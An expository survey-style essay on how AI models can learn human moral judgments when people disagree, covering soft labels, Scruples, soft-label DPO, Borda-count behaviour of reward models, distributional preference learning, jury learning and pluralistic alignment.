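Similarity also gives little guidance about outcomes unlike anything a person has judged before. If a new outcome is not similar to any known one, a Gaussian process returns its default prediction. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls the broader difficulty the value generalization problem. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to show it. Other people can still predict this because they know that he cares about his health and that scorpions threaten it.

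On his account, many values are instrumental, which means that people hold them because of what they expect an outcome to lead to. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value the outcome has in itself. Impact(o, x) is the expected value from another outcome x if o happens, minus the expected value from x if o doesn't happen. Suppose someone values having the flu at −10 and not having it at zero, and believes a vaccine cuts the risk from 20% to 5%. If vaccination has no value in itself, its total value is −0.5 − (−2), or 1.5. For someone who believes they are already immune, the total is zero.

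An AI that knew these relations could infer that people would want to avoid a new kind of catastrophe, even if nobody had expressed a view on it. The inference depends on what the person believes about causes, so the AI needs the kind of understanding that Rane and colleagues describe. The inference also takes r(o) as given. Learning r(o) may be the harder part for moral judgments, since many people think it is wrong to break a promise even when nobody is worse off. Similarity could help by suggesting which other acts people would object to in themselves.

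De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula but no experiment, and he leaves open what an AI should do when a value rests on a false belief. If someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless, a model could learn to predict either what they want now or what they would want if they knew the risks.

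## What should a model learn when people disagree about values?

Wynn and colleagues gave each action one average moral score, which hides any disagreement among the raters. Soft labels keep the disagreement, but disagreement over values can mean something different from disagreement over a photograph. A blurry photograph shows either a cat or a dog however people vote, but there may be no correct answer when people split 60/40 on whether an act was acceptable.

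Suppose 100 people read that someone ate a roommate's leftovers without asking, and 60 of them call this acceptable. The split could have at least three causes:

- Everyone is in doubt. They all assume that the roommates don't share food, and each person is torn and answers "acceptable" with a probability of 60%.
- People read the story differently. 60 assume that the roommates share food and 40 assume that they don't, but all 100 think it would be wrong without such an arrangement.
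- People are in settled conflict. They all assume that the roommates don't share food, but 60 consider leftovers fair game and 40 object to taking anything without asking.

All three crowds produce the same soft label, so training on it does not distinguish between them. But they would respond differently to new versions of the story. The table is based on the assumption that only people who were torn would change their minds if they learned the food was about to spoil.

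| Cause of the split | Original story | "They never share food" | "It would have spoiled overnight" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubt | 60% acceptable | 60% | Near 100% |
| Different readings | 60% acceptable | Near 0% | 60% |
| Settled conflict | 60% acceptable | 60% | 60% |

A model could fit people's original answers perfectly and still mispredict their answers to both new versions. Asking people how sure they are would reveal doubt, but telling the other two causes of disagreement apart requires knowing what people assumed or why they objected.

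In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), at least three people judged whether each of 1,482 tweets contained an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. They also had to write out the missing step, which shows how each of them read the tweet. In preliminary experiments, soft labels worked better than majority labels, especially on the tweets people disagreed about most. But the annotators were interpreting arguments about immigration and covid, not judging who was right.

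How a story is told can also change a model's verdict. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote personal dilemmas while keeping the conflict the same, and collected 129,156 verdicts from four language models. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after superficial edits but changed when the point of view changed. If people react the same way, some apparent moral disagreement comes from how the dilemma is told.

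### Verdicts from an online forum

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) was an early attempt to train models on the distribution of people's moral verdicts. It collected about 626,000 verdicts on 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers can blame the poster, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. Half the stories have eight verdicts or fewer.

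In a second, simpler task, five crowd workers chose the less ethical of two briefly described actions, such as telling a mother to quiet her toddler in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. The table shows the cross-entropy for the language model RoBERTa and an estimate of the best possible score given how much people disagree.

| Task | Majority labels | Soft labels | Best possible |
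| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories | 1.043 | 1.027 | 0.735 |
| Pairs of actions | 0.578 | 0.570 | 0.495 |

Soft labels closed only about 5% of the gap to the best possible score on the stories and 10% on the pairs. The researchers applied temperature scaling to every model, so the gain probably doesn't come only from lower confidence. They suspect the models struggled more with following a complicated story than with basic ethical judgments.

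They also point out that a prediction of 0.5 can mean either that people will probably split evenly or that they will probably be almost unanimous, with each answer equally likely to be the one they favor. To separate the two, they had the model output a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability to every possible split. With two answers, the distribution has two positive parameters, α₁ and α₂, and the average predicted share for the first answer is α₁ / (α₁ + α₂).

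If both parameters of the model's beta distribution are 50, it predicts a nearly even split, and five random voters would all agree only 7% of the time. If both are 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the five would agree 83% of the time, because the model predicts a lopsided vote without predicting which side will win. Training on vote counts can therefore teach the model to distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty. On the stories, this method matched ordinary soft labels in cross-entropy. It separates the model's uncertainty from the community's disagreement, but it can't show whether that disagreement reflects doubt, different readings of the story or conflict.

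### Do current models reproduce the spread?

Large language models were trained on far more moral argument than those 2020 models, so they might predict where people disagree without special training. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) tested this by asking a model about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments, then comparing the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. If 60% of people call an act acceptable and the model does so every time, the difference is 0.4.

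Models closely matched people's answers when people agreed but failed to reproduce the spread of answers when they disagreed. A model that always gave the majority answer would show the same pattern, so success on dilemmas where people agree is little evidence that a model has learned the distribution of human answers. A special prompting method narrowed the gap. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for the Moral Machine, a large study of whom people think a self-driving car should spare. Larger models matched people's overall preferences but followed them almost deterministically.

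Training a model to be a helpful assistant may make its answers match the spread of human opinion less closely. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to international opinion surveys with people's answers, before and after such training. For a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where zero is a perfect match. The distance between Americans' and Japanese people's answers was 0.26. The paper suggests that pretraining on text from many people teaches a model to give answers in proportion to how common they are, and that later training does not. The experiment covered only a few models, which are now old.

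Making models more capable may not fix this. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of American adults. Most models gave too much weight to the moral concerns that liberals emphasize and too little to those that conservatives emphasize, and the more advanced models from every major provider were further from the average American. The study notes that several human samples would make a better baseline than the one it used.

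### Finding the comments that divide people

A model that can't reproduce a moral disagreement might still detect one, so that a human moderator could take over. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) tested this in *What Majority Labels Hide*, using 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments.

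The researchers fine-tuned two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels, and on each annotator's labels separately. The three methods had almost the same macro-F1, from 0.751 to 0.755. The predicted share of "sexist" votes was off by an average of 25 percentage points with majority labels, 24 with soft labels and 23.5 with each annotator's labels.

That small average improvement involved a trade-off. Soft labels brought predictions closer to people's judgments on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. We would expect this pattern if soft labels had mostly made the models less confident about everything, as label smoothing does.

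To test whether models could identify disputed comments, Bazaid and Zubiaga calculated how often each model ranked a randomly chosen disputed comment as more uncertain than a randomly chosen unanimous one. Guessing would score 50%. Soft-label models scored 60% to 66%, compared with 59% to 60% for a simple model based on word frequencies. The highest score, 67%, came from a model trained on annotators' individual labels. Bazaid and Zubiaga conclude that a model trained to predict sexism has "only a weak signal of where annotators disagree".

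Three votes are also a poor measure of controversy. If 10% of a community would call a comment sexist, three randomly chosen members would still disagree about it 27% of the time. If the community were evenly divided, all three would agree 25% of the time. Some of the models' apparent failures may therefore come from errors in the target labels.

The study also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra labeled too many comments sexist, even when its prompt included the annotators' definition. In 35 of 89 such mistakes that the fine-tuned models avoided, the comment gave religious or modesty advice, such as telling Muslim women that the hijab is an obligation. All three annotators had judged 23 of those 35 comments not sexist. Whether the model was wrong depends on whose judgment counts, but it clearly hadn't learned these annotators' view.

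### When 50/50 means "no lesson"

Developers also train language models on preferences between pairs of answers. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. It normally treats each preference as a hard label.

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, adapted the method to soft labels. Let p be the share of people who prefer the first answer, and q the share implied by the model's current probabilities. The methods differ in how hard each pair pushes the model toward the first answer:

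- Ordinary DPO pushes with strength 1 − q, so it stops only when the model is certain.
- Conservative DPO pushes with strength p − q, so it stops when the model matches the people.
- Furuta's method pushes with strength (2p − 1)(1 − q′), where q′ is q after multiplying its log odds by 2p − 1.

The table compares them for a model that already has q at 0.6.

| Method | People split 60/40 | People split 50/50 |
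| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Conservative DPO | 0 | −0.10 |
| Furuta's method | 0.10 | 0 |

Conservative DPO is the closest to the soft-label training used for images. Furuta's method still pushes the model toward the majority's answer, but less strongly, and the model learns nothing from an even split. Furuta and colleagues justify this by interpreting a 50/50 label to mean that the two answers are equally good. That makes sense for two decent summaries of the same article, but for two answers about abortion, an even split could mean that each is unacceptable to half the readers. The model would still learn nothing from that pair.

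In a test of everyday planning, the trained model's plans beat GPT-4's 72% of the time with Furuta's method, 66% with ordinary DPO and 36% with conservative DPO. Conservative DPO was still the best at predicting preferences. Ordinary DPO predicted 94% of preferences correctly on familiar kinds of pairs, but only 62% to 66% when one answer came from a model absent from its training data. Matching the soft labels therefore improved predictions on unfamiliar pairs but made the plans worse. Furuta and colleagues explain that a text generator produces its likeliest answer, which may not be good even if the model has learned the distribution accurately.

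These soft labels came from a language model, PaLM 2-L, rather than people. The model estimated the probability that each answer was better, and it also judged the results. The experiment therefore shows how to use graded preferences, but it provides little evidence about groups of people with conflicting values.

### How hidden groups become a Borda count

Another common approach is to train a reward model on comparisons from many people, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model gives each answer a score u and assumes that

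P(a preferred to b) = exp u(a) / [exp u(a) + exp u(b)]

A model's training data usually doesn't show who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that if people compare every pair of answers equally often, the model's fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their total wins in comparisons with all the others.

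This follows from the gradient of cross-entropy. The derivative with respect to an answer's score is its predicted wins minus its observed wins, summed over all the other answers. Training converges where this derivative is zero, so each answer's total predicted wins equal its total observed wins. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more observed wins.

Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and two people rank them B, C, A.

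| Pair | Votes | Fitted model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 3 to 2 | 42% prefer A |
| A against C | 3 to 2 | 78% prefer A |
| B against C | 5 to 0 | 82% prefer B |

B has seven wins, A has six and C has two. B therefore gets the highest score, though three of the five people prefer A to B. The model predicts that 58% would prefer B to A, but 40% do. It can't fit all three comparisons with one score per answer, so it fits each answer's total number of wins.

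If C were not an option, A would beat B by 3 to 2. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B would drop to five wins and A would come first with six. B still looks like a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank A last. However, developers who fit a reward model may not realize that they have chosen a voting rule.

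The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, American aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and would lose 1 unit of value from reading about it, while the other 20% would gain 10. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units per user on average, but 80% of users would vote against it. They prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record the size of the gain or loss.

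The voting rule is harmless when the hidden context acts like noise that is independent and identically distributed for every answer, because the fitted scores then usually rank the answers by average value. Careless clicks and momentary doubts might roughly meet this condition. Disagreements between groups with opposing values don't, because the groups differ in a consistent direction on particular answers.

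Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces each answer's score with a range of possible scores. One version gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and minimizes

−ln Φ([μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[σ(a)² + σ(b)²])

when someone prefers a to b. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model expects 76% of people to prefer a. If both standard deviations are 3, it expects 59%. A large σ can therefore flag an answer that people value very differently.

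They tested the method on comparisons that Anthropic had collected with two instructions, one to choose the more helpful response and the other to choose the more harmless one. The model wasn't told which instruction applied. From the text, it could explain 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the mixture, so the method detected the hidden conflict.

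The wider range of scores was also useful for safety. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A distributional version that rated each response by the bottom 1% of its possible scores did so on 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. But this method comes close to giving a veto to whoever likes an answer least. That may make sense for instructions on building a weapon, but much less for a contested moral question, where any clear answer will offend someone.

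### Predicting each person's answer

A range of scores shows how much people disagree but not who disagrees. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict each annotator's ratings instead. Their data came from 17,280 people who rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments on a scale from 0 to 4. The model combined separate representations of the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation.

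A developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for instance six men and six women. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts their ratings of a new comment, averages the ratings within each jury, and takes the median across juries. The table shows how far, on average, the predictions were from individual annotators' ratings.

| Model | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| One prediction for everyone | 0.90 |
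| Knows the annotator's groups | 0.81 |
| Knows the groups and the individual | 0.61 |

Group membership accounts for only about a third of the improvement, so people who share a race, gender and party still differ a lot. The single prediction was also less accurate for some groups than others. Its error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the full model.

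Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online moderators to design juries, and could analyze the choices of 16. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times the share among the annotators, and the juries changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jury therefore matters in practice, but we can't tell whether the changed decisions were better because there was no agreed standard to compare them with.

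More recent methods need less data about each group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes group preference optimization, which adapts a model to a group from a few examples. But a model can match a group's answers without learning the group's values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on decisions in organizations and found that, in one field, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well they followed the organization's own decision process. Several explanations can fit the same answers and lead to different answers later.

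### Predict, represent or decide

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could respect disagreement. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user specifies. An Overton model, named after the range of opinions a society finds acceptable, presents all the reasonable answers together. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present answers this way, whereas an earlier system needed several.

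Predicting the distribution of people's judgments is the right goal for forecasting a survey or a community's reaction, but sampling answers from it is a strange way to give advice. A model that answered "acceptable" 60% of the time and "unacceptable" 40% of the time would give opposite answers to two people with the same question 48% of the time. It would also produce harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless developers filtered those out.

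Representing groups separately avoids blending their views into an average that nobody holds, but it risks stereotyping people, especially when a broad label like "conservative" stands for millions of them. Presenting several answers avoids choosing between them, but it can make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one. It also doesn't help a system that must either delete a comment or leave it up.

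In those cases someone has to choose a procedure. Sorensen and colleagues propose predicting how much each member of a jury would value each answer and combining these values with an explicit rule. One family of rules has a setting α for how much weight to give the people who do worst:

w = [(1/n) Σ vᵢ^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α))

Here vᵢ is the value for juror i, and n is the number of jurors. At α = 0, w is the average of the jurors' values. It approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 1, and the lowest value as α grows without limit. Suppose one answer is worth 10 to three jurors and 1 to the other two, while a second is worth 5 to everyone. The first wins on the average (6.4 against 5), but the second wins on the geometric mean (5 against 4.0) and on the lowest value (5 against 1).

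The formula shows the trade-off, but it doesn't determine which α is fair. Using it also requires assuming that one person's 10 means the same as another's, and that a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another, which many philosophers deny.

### Opinion is not a verdict

A common objection is that a distribution of people's judgments describes what they think but doesn't establish what to do. An act isn't right just because 60% of people approve of it, and 60% of a past society might have approved of slavery. Some researchers accept this limit. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls distributional pluralism a "descriptive approach", and Lourie and colleagues say that predicting a community's norms is a separate problem from deciding which norms to build into a system.

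I think the objection is correct, but it applies at least as strongly to majority labels, which also describe opinion and add an unstated rule that the largest group wins. A soft label leaves the decision open, so someone can apply a different rule, consult the people affected or refuse to automate the decision. It misleads only when a developer treats the most likely answer as the correct one.

The labels also depend on who was asked. The *Scruples* verdicts come from people who chose to comment on one forum, and Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate in another. Delphi, a later model, was trained on 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, one Moroccan annotator labeled 33% of comments sexist and another labeled 55%, so replacing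 a single person could noticeably change the labels.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend naming the population a model should match, which lets others object to the choice but doesn't justify it. Gordon and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid choosing whose views count. In their toxicity data, the default jury was 74% White because of who labeled the data. A developer can correct that by reweighting the annotators, but only for groups that are in the data and only if someone recorded which annotators belonged to them.
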